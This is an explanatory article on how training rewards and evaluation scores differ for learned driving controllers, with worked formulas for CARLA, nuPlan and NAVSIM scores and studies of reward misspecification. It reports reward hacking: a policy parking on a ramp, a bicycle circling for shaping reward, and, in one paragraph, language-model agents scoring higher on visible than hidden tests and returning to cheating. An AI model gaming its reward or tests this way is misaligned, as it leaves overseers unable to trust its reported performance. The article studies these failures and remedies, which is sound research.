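# Training rewards, evaluation scores and shortcut strategies in learned driving controllers

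## How a driving controller is trained and how it is graded

A learned driving controller is a program that steers, accelerates and brakes a car by a rule it learned from examples or practice. Older systems follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Researchers develop most learned controllers in simulators, where mistakes made during trial and error cause no harm. They use two formulas, both of which are incomplete measures of good driving. The first calculates the training reward, a number that the learning algorithm tries to increase by adjusting the rule. The second calculates the evaluation score, which researchers use to rank the finished controller against others.

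The rule is called a policy, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) define in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* as a mapping from each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions. In practice it is usually a neural network. The one in the example below has about 2 million adjustable parameters. Its input is mainly a top-down drawing of the road, traffic lights, other cars and pedestrians. It outputs one value for steering and one for throttle or brake.

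### A drive of two kilometres

Take a 2 km route in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with 3D towns and moving traffic. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a controller of the same name there and tested it on 36 routes of 1 to 2 km. At every time step of training, their program works out what percentage of the route the car has just covered. One metre out of 2,000 is 0.05 per cent, so a step in which the car moves one metre earns 0.05 points. If the car is meanwhile breaking a rule that it might sometimes have to break, such as the speed limit, a factor below 1 shrinks the payment: with a factor of 0.5, say, the metre earns 0.025. A collision or a run red light ends the drive on the spot and costs one more point. In symbols:

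r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

Here r is the training reward, RC is the percentage of the route covered in this step, each p is a factor between 0 and 1 for one kind of minor fault, and T is 1 when the car collides or runs a red light and 0 otherwise. A car that completes the route without fault earns 100 points. A car that runs a red light at the 1,500-metre mark has earned 75 points, loses 1 and can't earn any more, so it finishes with 74.

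The same fault affects the evaluation score differently. The car drives on after running the red light, and the scoring program calculates the score only when the drive is over. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by an infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and falls to about 0.71 after a single red light under the current rules. A car that finishes the route with no other infractions therefore scores about 71.

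What the learning algorithm tries to raise is not any single reward but the return, the sum of the rewards over a drive. Most algorithms discount later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. Jaeger and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as the same reward now. A car that covers one metre per step and receives 0.05 on each of 2,000 steps has a discounted return of about 5 at the start. A car that covers two metres per step and receives 0.1 on each of 1,000 steps has a discounted return of about 10, although both collect 100 points before discounting. Discounting therefore favours the faster drive even though no term in the reward is given for speed, and for this reason Jaeger and colleagues left out a bonus for early arrival.

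In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial to raise its return. The policy drives, the algorithm compares the returns that followed different actions and shifts the parameters towards the actions with better returns, and the cycle repeats. CaRL trained this way for 300 million time steps in CARLA, which took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors. Imitation learning works without a reward. The algorithm presents recorded situations and adjusts the policy until its output matches what the recorded driver did. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the known weakness of imitation, which is that errors compound. A small deviation carries the car into a situation missing from the recordings, where the next deviation is likely to be larger. Imitation learning also has a training formula, typically the distance between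 the planned path and the human one, and that formula differs from the evaluation score just as a reward can.

### Three evaluation scores

Most of the results on learned driving in simulators use one of three scores. For CARLA the main one is the driving score, DS. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* give it for each route as

DS = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is the infraction penalty. P starts at 1 and falls with each collision, red light, stop sign or other listed fault, by more for the graver ones. A controller's overall DS is the average over all routes. It is therefore not the product of its average route completion and its average penalty, and a reader who multiplies those two columns of a results table will get a different number.

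nuPlan, the benchmark that Karnchanachari and colleagues built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, starts its simulations from recorded moments and lets the controller drive for 15 seconds. Its closed-loop score, CLS, has two parts:

CLS = gates × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 4 SC + 2 C) / 16

The part in brackets is a weighted average of four terms, each between 0 and 1. TTC is time to collision, the time until the car would hit something if both kept their present speed and heading. EP is ego progress, the progress of the controlled car (the "ego") relative to the human expert's. SC is speed-limit compliance, and C is comfort, which depends on limits for acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The gates are multipliers that can reduce the whole score to zero. They cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against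 the traffic and making hardly any progress. *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives some of the thresholds. TTC counts as 1 above 0.95 seconds and as 0 otherwise. Driving more than 6 metres in an oncoming lane sets the score to zero, and driving between 2 and 6 metres there halves it. Progress below 20 per cent of the expert's also sets the score to zero.

CLS is a closed-loop measure, meaning that the car's actions affect the situations it faces next. The other vehicles may follow recorded paths or react to the car, and this choice changes the results considerably. In the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, an imitation-trained planner called Diffusion Planner scored 89.6 out of 100 among recorded vehicles and 82.7 among reacting ones, while CaRL went from 91.3 to 90.6. The recorded human drive, replayed by a tracking controller, fell from 93.5 to 80.3 because a replay cannot respond when the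 surrounding cars stop following the recording, and it runs into them.

The third score belongs to NAVSIM, a benchmark for planners that work from real camera and laser data. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes a shorter test. The planner receives one recorded scene and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path in steps of a tenth of a second, while everyone else moves as in the recording. Some papers call this closed loop, *FlowR2A* (2026) among them, but the planner gets no second look at the scene, and *S2Planner* (2026) rightly limits what follows from the result: it says nothing about long drives among people who react. The score is the Predictive Driver Model Score, PDMS, after the rule-based planner from which it comes:

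PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

| Term | What it measures | Possible values | Example plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | Whether the car causes a collision | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| DAC, drivable-area compliance | Whether the car stays on the drivable surface | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| EP, ego progress | Distance along the route, relative to what the rule-based planner achieves safely | 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
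| TTC, time to collision | Whether the car keeps its safety margin throughout | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| C, comfort | Whether acceleration and jerk stay within limits | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The example plan advances 24 metres and the rule-based planner advances 30, so EP is 0.8. The plan loses no other points, so its PDMS is 1 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 11/12, or about 0.92. If the plan had instead covered the full 30 metres by closing up on the car in front and losing its safety margin, EP would be 1, TTC would be 0, and the score would be 7/12, or about 0.58. If the original plan had clipped a traffic cone, NC would be 0.5 and the score about 0.46. If it had put one wheel off the road, the score would be zero regardless of comfort.

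Papers usually report PDMS on a scale of 100, averaged over about 12,000 test scenes. *S2Planner* and *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) both warn that the formula holds for each scene but not for the averages. For example, suppose one scene is perfect, so its PDMS is 1. In a second scene the car hits a pedestrian, with EP = 0.8, TTC = 0 and C = 1, so its PDMS is 0. The average PDMS is 0.5, but applying the formula to the averaged sub-scores gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

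### Why designers do not simply train on the score

Although DS is the final measure, it is hard to train on directly because it arrives only at the end of a route. CaRL averaged 16.4 km/h on its test routes, so a 2 km route takes more than seven minutes at that speed. The algorithm would then have to work out which of several thousand steering and pedal actions produced the score. Discounting makes this harder, because with γ = 0.99, a perfect score of 100 that arrives after 2,000 steps has a discounted value of less than a millionth of a point at the start of the drive.

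Gates also make early training difficult, because an untrained car crashes on nearly every attempt. If every crash reduces the reward to zero, a drive that ends after 50 metres gets the same reward as one that ends after 500, and the algorithm has no signal for how to improve. Jaeger and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they designed their own reward. Any factor for a fault that an untrained car cannot avoid, such as discomfort, has to stay above zero, or the car gets no reward. The deduction for a crash also has to be small, or driving brings less reward than staying still.

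*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that the most basic progress reward is given for reaching the destination, and that the usual denser substitutes reward distance travelled or speed at each step. Designers use these substitutes because they come earlier and more often, which makes them easier to learn from. They are also less exact, because a car can earn some of them while driving away from its destination.

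Many designers also add a shaping reward for habits they associate with good driving, such as keeping close to the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues formally describe the learner's reward as the sum of a true reward, which measures the outcomes people care about, and a shaping reward, which is meant to speed up learning. They advise designers to specify the two separately, to use a known method for adding the shaping reward safely, and to make the total true reward equal to the main evaluation metric where possible.

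Jaeger and colleagues compared their plain reward with that of Roach, a 2021 controller that is rewarded at every step for matching a speed, position and orientation set by hand-written rules. With 256 samples per policy update, the Roach reward led to a DS of 34 and the plain reward to 21. With 1,024 samples per update, the Roach reward led to a DS of 2 and the plain reward to 38. The case for dense guidance therefore depended on the learning method as well as on the driving task. It was sound under the training recipe that most people used, but much weaker under another.

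Training rewards sometimes differ from the evaluation score for a practical reason. A nuPlan simulation runs for its full 15 seconds even if the car has already finished its route, and faults count against the score until the end. A reward for route progress stops once the car finishes the route. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a small constant bonus, which CLS does not contain, for every further step without a serious fault, so that the car keeps driving carefully.

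### Two gaps

The training reward therefore differs from the evaluation score. The two formulas may weight the same terms differently, or one may include a term that the other lacks. They may also treat the same event differently, as when running a red light ends a drive in training but only scales down the score in evaluation. As a result, a policy that earns a high reward can still get a poor score.

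A further gap lies between the evaluation score and the driving that the designers intend, and no results table shows it, because the table consists of scores. Removing the first gap does nothing about this one. The simplest way to remove the first is to use the score as the reward, and the table below shows what would happen if someone did that with DS. (It passes over the practical difficulties just described.)

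| What the car does | Reward of Jaeger and colleagues | DS | DS used as the reward | Intended driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits another car | Falls | Falls | Falls | Unwanted |
| Speeds on an empty road | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unwanted |
| Brakes and accelerates harshly | Falls beyond wide limits | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unwanted |

With DS as the reward, training and grading agree in every row, but neither formula discourages speeding or harsh braking, which are still unwanted. In these two respects, the reward that DS replaced was closer to the designers' intentions. A mismatch between reward and score can therefore be a deliberate correction for something the score leaves out, rather than a mistake.

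*FlowR2A* builds its training reward from the PDM score (PDMS), the same score used to evaluate it. Xu and colleagues train part of their planner to predict the components of PDMS. The planner then proposes 64 paths for each scene and chooses the one with the highest predicted PDMS. It scores 93.8, against 94.8 for the recorded human drivers, but there are several reasons to be cautious about taking this as a measure of how well it drives. PDMS has no term for the speed limit, though CLS does, and none for traffic lights, which only the later extended version, EPDMS, added. The human drivers also score only 87.5 out of 100 for progress, against 91.0 for the planner, so they lose points for not going further even though they presumably had reasons not to.

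The choice of test scenes also affects scores. *NAVSIM* reports that a program that holds its speed and heading and ignores its surroundings scored 79 on the unselected recordings, against 91 for the humans. In response, *NAVSIM* removed the easy scenes. Under the same scoring formula, the program then scored 22 and the humans 95.

An average can also hide a complete failure on one component. A drive in nuPlan that is perfect except for a comfort value of zero still scores 14/16, or 87.5 out of 100. For this reason, *nuPlan-R* (2025), a revision of the benchmark with more realistic traffic, reports alongside CLS the share of scenarios in which every core component exceeds 0.5, which excludes such a drive.

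Additions of this kind narrow the second gap, but nobody can say by how much, because no complete description of intended driving exists to compare a score with. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators want different things from the same car, and what they want varies from place to place. Knox and colleagues looked for an established way to measure how well a formula fits the interests of the people it affects, but had found none by 2021. The common practice they knew of was for designers to train a policy, watch it drive, and judge informally whether the formula had encouraged behavior they did not want.

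## How different weights lead to different driving

Two formulas can contain the same terms and still favour different driving, because each formula multiplies its terms by its own weights. Take an invented example. A car on an open road chooses a single speed, v, in metres per second. Speed has a value, but risk grows with the square of speed:

value = v − w × 0.01v²

Here w is the weight on risk. As the speed v increases, the value rises and then falls. It peaks at v = 50/w, where its slope, 1 − 0.02wv, is zero. The best speed is 10 m/s when w = 5 and 20 m/s when w = 2.5.

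Now suppose that designers train a policy with w = 2.5 and grade it with w = 5.

| Speed (m/s) | Training reward (w = 2.5) | Evaluation score (w = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.38 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 15 | 9.38 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |

The training reward and the score both rise with speed up to 10 m/s. Beyond that, the reward keeps rising while the score falls, so a designer who watches only the reward sees steady progress throughout. The learning algorithm maximizes the reward, so the policy settles at 20 m/s. It scores 0 at that speed, the same as a parked car, although it could have scored 5.

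In this example, doubling the weight on risk lowers the score less than halving it does. A policy trained with the doubled weight, w = 10, drives at 5 m/s and scores 3.75. This is a loss of 1.25 points, compared with 5 points when the weight is halved.

### Ratios and thresholds

Only the ratios between weights matter. If speed has weight a and risk has weight b, the best speed is 50a/b, so weights of 1 and 5 lead to the same driving as weights of 10 and 50. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, rely on the more general fact that multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For added constants, this assumes that all drives last equally long. If a car can end its drive early, a constant bonus per step favours long drives and a constant deduction favours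 short ones.

A single weight is a poor guide to how cautious a policy will be, because its size is meaningful only relative to the other weights. The highway-merging reward in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) subtracts 320 points for a collision and adds 0.3 for a successful merge, less than a thousandth as much.

Many driving decisions are choices between a few distinct options, and weights affect these decisions differently. In another invented example, a car at a junction can wait, merge into a normal gap or force its way into a small one. Each option's value is the number of seconds it saves minus w times its risk.

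| Option | Seconds saved | Risk | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | w is above 6 |
| Merge | 6 | 1 | w is between 2 and 6 |
| Force in | 8 | 2 | w is below 2 |

Halving w from 5 to 2.5 doubled the speed on the open road but changes nothing here, because the car merges either way. Lowering w from 2.1 to 1.9, however, makes the car force its way in. If the evaluation score uses w = 5, every training weight between 2 and 6 leads to the best possible score of 1, and a weight just below 2 leads to −2. A designer who tries a few weights, sees no effect and concludes that the weight is unimportant may not have reached the threshold.

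Some recent controllers take their reward weights as an input, so the effect of changing the weights can be seen directly. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained one network to drive all the cars in a simulated scene. Each car got its own random weights at the start of each drive. The network received those weights along with the traffic situation, so it learned a driving style for each setting of the weights. The method comes from GigaFlow, a 2025 system that learned by driving among copies of itself.

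After training, Distelzweig and colleagues fixed three settings. The aggressive one has a collision weight of 0.2 and no discomfort penalty, while the cautious one has a collision weight of 3 and the largest discomfort penalty. The aggressive cars tended to drive faster and overtake more often. The setting also affected how well a separate, unchanged planner did when driving among these cars. In dense scenes, it scored 58.4 out of 100 among aggressive cars and 44.3 among cautious ones.

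The cars' driving style did not always match their weights. One car with the middle setting failed to complete a left turn, and one aggressive car drove in the wrong lane. The three settings also differ in how fast a car may be going when it reaches its goal, which is part of the task rather than a weight. *CounterPlay* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, which restarts the same frozen policy from the same moment with the same random draws and changes only the weights that govern style. The goal and the deadline stay fixed, so a difference in outcome is much easier to attribute to the weights.

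### Sums, products and time

Formulas can also combine the same terms in different ways. Distelzweig and colleagues train with a sum, in which a collision subtracts the same amount however the rest of the drive goes. Their evaluation score multiplies a weighted average of comfort, lane alignment and lane centring by three gates, which set the score to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. A collision therefore removes whatever the drive would otherwise have scored, which is nothing if the car was not going to reach its goal anyway.

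Suppose that a careful policy reaches its goal in 80 per cent of drives and never crashes, while a bold policy reaches its goal in 95 per cent and crashes in the other 5. Reaching the goal earns 1 point in training, so the careful policy averages 0.8 and the bold one averages 0.95 minus 0.05 times the collision penalty. The careful policy therefore earns more when the penalty is above 3. Distelzweig and colleagues wrote two versions of their training reward, with penalties of 1.5 and 4 for a collision at 10 m/s. The bold policy would earn more under the first version and the careful policy under the second. If both policies drive equally smoothly, the bold one gets the higher evaluation score whatever the collision weight in training, because a crash and a failure to arrive both score zero.

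Their results include a real example of this. Among cars that replayed recorded drives, a learned planner caused a collision in 21.2 per cent of dense scenes. A rule-based controller, which keeps its lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead, did so in 3.6 per cent. The learned planner still scored higher, 38.8 to 12.1, because it reached its goal in 63.7 per cent of scenes and the rule-based controller did so in 12.4 per cent. Replayed cars can't react, which probably inflates the number of collisions, but the two controllers ranked the same way when the other cars could react.

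The learned planner's training reward had no term for comfort, and the planner scored 29 out of 100 on comfort, compared with 93 for the rule-based controller. A perfect comfort score would have raised the learned planner's overall score by only about 9 points, because comfort makes up a fifth of the weighted average and counts only in successful drives.

Discounting also changes the effective weights. At CaRL's discount factor, a weight of 5 on a risk 69 steps ahead acts like a weight of 2.5 on an immediate one, the same change that doubled the speed on the open road. DS, CLS and PDMS do not discount, so a training reward with exactly the same weights as the score can still lead to different driving if an action's benefits come early and its harms come late.

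A time horizon has the same effect, but more harshly, because everything beyond it has a weight of zero. NAVSIM grades four-second plans, so a plan loses no points for making an emergency stop necessary in the sixth second. But a longer horizon is not always better. Distelzweig and colleagues also built a planner that tests several actions in simulation before choosing one. In dense traffic, its score fell when it looked more than one second ahead. They attribute this to its forecasts, which make it too cautious because they assume that other drivers don't respond to the car.

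### Nine flawed rewards

Evidence that flawed rewards mislead learned policies consisted mostly of scattered examples until Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the matter systematically. They used four simulated tasks: controlling automated cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For these tasks they wrote nine flawed training rewards, trained policies on them and graded the results with a separate evaluation score. (They call the training reward the proxy and the evaluation score the true reward.) They sorted the flaws into three types:

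- Misweighting: the two formulas contain the same terms but give them different relative importance. For example, both count commute time and acceleration, but the training reward counts acceleration for less.
- Ontological error: the formulas use different quantities to stand for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time as a measure of congestion.
- Scope error: the training reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

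| Task | Flaw in the training reward | Type | Does the score fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
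| COVID | Too small a weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | No term for political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too small a penalty for jerky movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine rewards lowered the score, four of them abruptly. Only one of the four misweightings lowered it, compared with three of the four ontological errors, but these numbers are too small to show which type of error is more harmful.

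In the traffic experiment, setting the penalty for lane changes too low did harm, but setting the penalty for acceleration too low did not. This may be because a weight matters only if a policy can gain something by neglecting the term, though the experiment did not test this. A car in a line of traffic gains little from accelerating hard because the car ahead limits its speed, but it may gain a good deal by changing lanes.

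The conclusion about acceleration is also less certain than it appears in the table. One of the three researchers labelled policies from the same experiments as acceptable or problematic to test automatic detectors of bad policies. The labels cover misweighted rewards on two road layouts, with 7 of 10 policies labelled problematic on one and 9 of 12 on the other. These counts are hard to reconcile with one of the two misweightings being harmless. However, the labels compare policies with one another, so "problematic" may mean only that a policy did worse than the rest of its group.

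### The parked car

The best-known result concerns cars merging onto a highway from an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which a driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car ahead. The learned policy controls the acceleration of each automated car, using the position and speed of that car and of its neighbours in front and behind. The evaluation score depends on average commute time, but the training reward uses average speed, which seems to measure the same thing.

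Automated cars controlled by smaller neural networks merged and slightly slowed the highway traffic, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. When they stopped, average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room. Average commute time also rose sharply because the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

The two measures diverge because a parked car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, since its own speed can't go below zero, but can add without limit to the average commute time. In an invented example, nine cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and a tenth is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 17 m/s and each commute takes 59 seconds. If it parks, the other nine travel at 20 m/s and the average speed is 18 m/s, so parking raises the training reward. Nine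 commutes then take 50 seconds, but the tenth never ends. After ten minutes, the average commute time is already 105 seconds and still growing.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, repeated the experiment while testing a remedy that keeps policies close to human-like driving. Their score is negative total commute time, in thousands. Automated cars that followed a model of human driving scored −2.28. Training directly on commute time improved the score to −0.93, while training on average speed without the remedy lowered it to −57.38, about 25 times worse than the human-like driving. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, report the same blocked ramp. They also found that several methods for learning a reward from human preferences became unstable as preferences were added, because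 small changes in the reward could cause large changes in how well the policy performed. Such instability is to be expected near a threshold like the one between merging and forcing in. Both groups used the same benchmark, so their results confirm that the effect is reproducible but not that it occurs on other roads.

The two teams that measured how closely speed and commute time agree got opposite results. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between training reward and evaluation score in the merge case, the only negative one among the cases they examined. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one. The difference probably comes from whose driving they measured. Laidlaw and colleagues used human-like drivers, who rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, whereas Pan and colleagues used policies in training. Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow as long as no car stops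 indefinitely, so a designer who checks it against ordinary driving will find nothing wrong with it.

More recent rewards for merging include terms that discourage parking. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) weights the average speed on the highway and the average speed on the merging lane separately. In the ten-car example, a plain average gives the nine highway cars a combined weight of 0.9 and the merging car 0.1. Parking stops being worthwhile once the merging car's weight exceeds about 0.18 times the highway cars' combined weight, so equal weights would remove the incentive to park. The 0.3 reward for a successful merge in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* also discourages parking, since a parked car never earns it.

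Researchers disagree about which formula is faulty. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the average speed of all vehicles in merging traffic as one of its correct rewards, and notes that each additional unit of speed counts the same for every car. Because of that property, parking one car can raise the reward if it lets nine others go faster. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treat health risk as the flawed reward and cost as the true one, while Laidlaw and colleagues do the reverse. Calling a strategy a shortcut therefore requires a judgement about what people want, which can't be derived from the formulas.

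*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) provides a larger example of what Pan and colleagues call a scope error. The study simulated commuting on the road networks of Ingolstadt, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins, with 523. The automated cars learned their routes over 10,000 simulated days. When they chose routes selfishly, the human drivers' journeys became longer than before the automated cars arrived. A reward that covers only the automated cars omits that delay.

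### More capable policies

Pan and colleagues also tested whether more capable policies exploit flawed rewards more. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. As the networks grew, the training reward generally rose and the evaluation score fell. In four cases the score fell abruptly at a particular size, where the policy visibly changed strategy, as with the parked car. These drops were hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

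The training-time experiment used Riverraid, with a reward that penalised jerky movement too little. Longer training at first raised both the reward and the score, but then the reward kept rising while the score fell, as in the speed example beyond 10 m/s. This reward is listed as harmless in the table because the table covers changes in network size, not training time.

The traffic experiment varied the precision of control by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the training reward roughly the same but lowered the score. Better information had a similar but weaker effect in the COVID task, where more testing for infections left the reward about the same and lowered the score slightly. In both experiments, someone watching only the training reward would not have noticed any change.

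Recent work on language models is divided on whether capability makes the problem worse. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest still had one. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is closer to Pan and colleagues and concludes that such failures are a structural result of optimising imperfect objectives with capable models. The two findings are compatible, because a language model can read a specification and work out what the tests are meant to check, so greater ability can help it do what the designers intended. Pan and colleagues' traffic policies receive only a number and have no description of the task to interpret.

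*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found a threshold effect in language models that resembles the one in the junction example. After a phase of solving problems legitimately, the models went back to cheating, and they did so sooner when the experimenters reduced the number of correct solutions that could count towards learning. The return to cheating depended on how much reward legitimate solutions earned relative to cheating.

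None of this shows how common harmful mismatches are in driving. Pan and colleagues wrote the nine rewards to study flaws, so five out of nine does not estimate how often a designer's honest attempt goes wrong. Only four of the nine concern driving, and those use two simple road layouts, no cameras, and simulated humans who all follow one formula. The choice of traffic can greatly affect results. The learned planner of Distelzweig and colleagues caused collisions in 0.5 per cent of dense scenes when surrounded by copies of itself and in 4 per cent when surrounded by cars following the Intelligent Driver Model. The network sizes don't carry over either. In the merge case, Pan and colleagues' well-behaved reference network had a single hidden layer of four units, whereas CaRL has about 2 million parameters.

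### Why the score rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

In a simplified, invented example, a car has ten minutes, which it can spend driving fast, driving with a wide safety gap or standing idle. In training, each fast minute earns 2 points and each careful minute earns 1. The evaluation score reverses these weights. Idle minutes earn nothing in either.

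| Stage of training | Fast | Careful | Idle | Training reward | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Idle time used up | 6 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The weights are wrong from the start, but the error does little harm while the car still has idle time. Early in training, the algorithm replaces idle minutes with both careful and fast driving, which raises both the reward and the score. Once no idle time remains, it can raise the reward only by replacing careful minutes with fast ones. Each minute replaced adds one point to the reward and subtracts one from the score.

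The general version describes each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. This list is a point in a space with one dimension for each situation-action pair. The return is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that pair. A reward therefore corresponds to a direction in this space, and training moves the policy as far as possible in that direction. The evaluation score corresponds to another direction.

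The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. Training that starts inside the solid moves straight in the reward's direction, which also raises the score if the angle between the reward's direction and the score's is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, such as the ten-minute limit in the example, it turns and moves along the face, and this new direction may lower the score. Each further face turns the policy again, so the risk of lowering the score grows as training continues.

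The corners also explain abrupt changes in behavior. In a small example with two situations and two actions, Karwowski and colleagues show that the policy ends up at a different corner once the angle between reward and score passes a threshold. A car's switch from merging to forcing its way in corresponds to such a jump between corners.

From this they derive a rule for stopping training early. The designer has to supply an upper limit, θ, for the angle between the reward and the unknown score. After each step of training, the rule divides the gain in reward by the distance that the policy has moved in the space. Training stops as soon as this ratio would fall below

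sin θ × length of the reward vector

The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, but the formal statement is correct. In the ten-minute example, with fast and careful minutes as the two axes, the angle is about 37 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The first stretch gains 10 points of reward over a distance of 4.47, a ratio of 2.24, so training continues. The second would gain 4 points over 5.66, a ratio of 0.71, so training stops with a score of 14 instead of 10. Stopping early can't reach the best possible score, which is 20 for ten careful minutes.

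Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and training settings. The score rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them, more often when the angle was larger, and the stopping rule prevented every fall. However, the rule also lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the attainable score, depending on the type of environment, because it stops as soon as any score within the angle θ might begin to fall. If the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Falls were smaller for policies that discounted the future more heavily, though this relationship was weak.

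Nobody has yet shown that the rule is practical for driving. The tests used small grids, trees and random networks with at most a few hundred situations, while a car's position and speed vary continuously. In larger environments, estimating how often a policy takes each action in each situation requires many simulated drives and gives a noisy result. The geometry also assumes that the score is a sum over individual steps, so the guarantee does not directly cover DS, CLS or PDMS, which are products.

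## How rewards for good habits become targets

A shaping reward gives a policy points for behaviour that usually leads to the goal. Like average speed in the merging experiment, it is a proxy, so a policy can sometimes collect the points without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a given place. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but deducted nothing for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

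Adding up the rewards over one loop explains why. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, the circle has a radius of 30 metres, and the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer but loses nothing for moving away. During each loop, its distance from the goal varies between 970 and 1,030 metres, so it earns 60 points on the half that brings it closer. Riding straight to the goal earns a total of 1,000 points. After 17 loops, or 3.2 km, the circling bicycle has earned 1,020 points, and it can keep earning more for as long as the simulation runs.

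A penalty for wasted time does not necessarily help. In Klassen's simplified version, the bicycle moves along a row of four positions with the goal at the end. Each move loses 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each forward move except the one into the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back then earns 1 point, and the bicycle can still collect the 100 points afterwards, so another detour always raises its total.

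A forum post, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, gives a second-hand account of a similar failure in a soccer robot. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded the robot for touching the ball, because possession is important in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

### Shaping without a profit from detours

The bicycle would have had no reason to circle if riding away had cost as much as riding closer earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this idea into a theorem. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state, meaning every situation the car can be in. When the car goes from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

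F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Whichever potential the designer chooses, the policies that are best with F are also best without it, subject to some conditions on how drives end.

To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards over a drive through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every other term between the first and the last (a telescoping sum). As the drive gets longer, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, and provided that Φ stays within fixed limits, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the car starts. F therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount. As Klassen notes, this means nearly-best policies stay nearly best, and one that falls 5 points short of the best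 without shaping also falls 5 points short with it.

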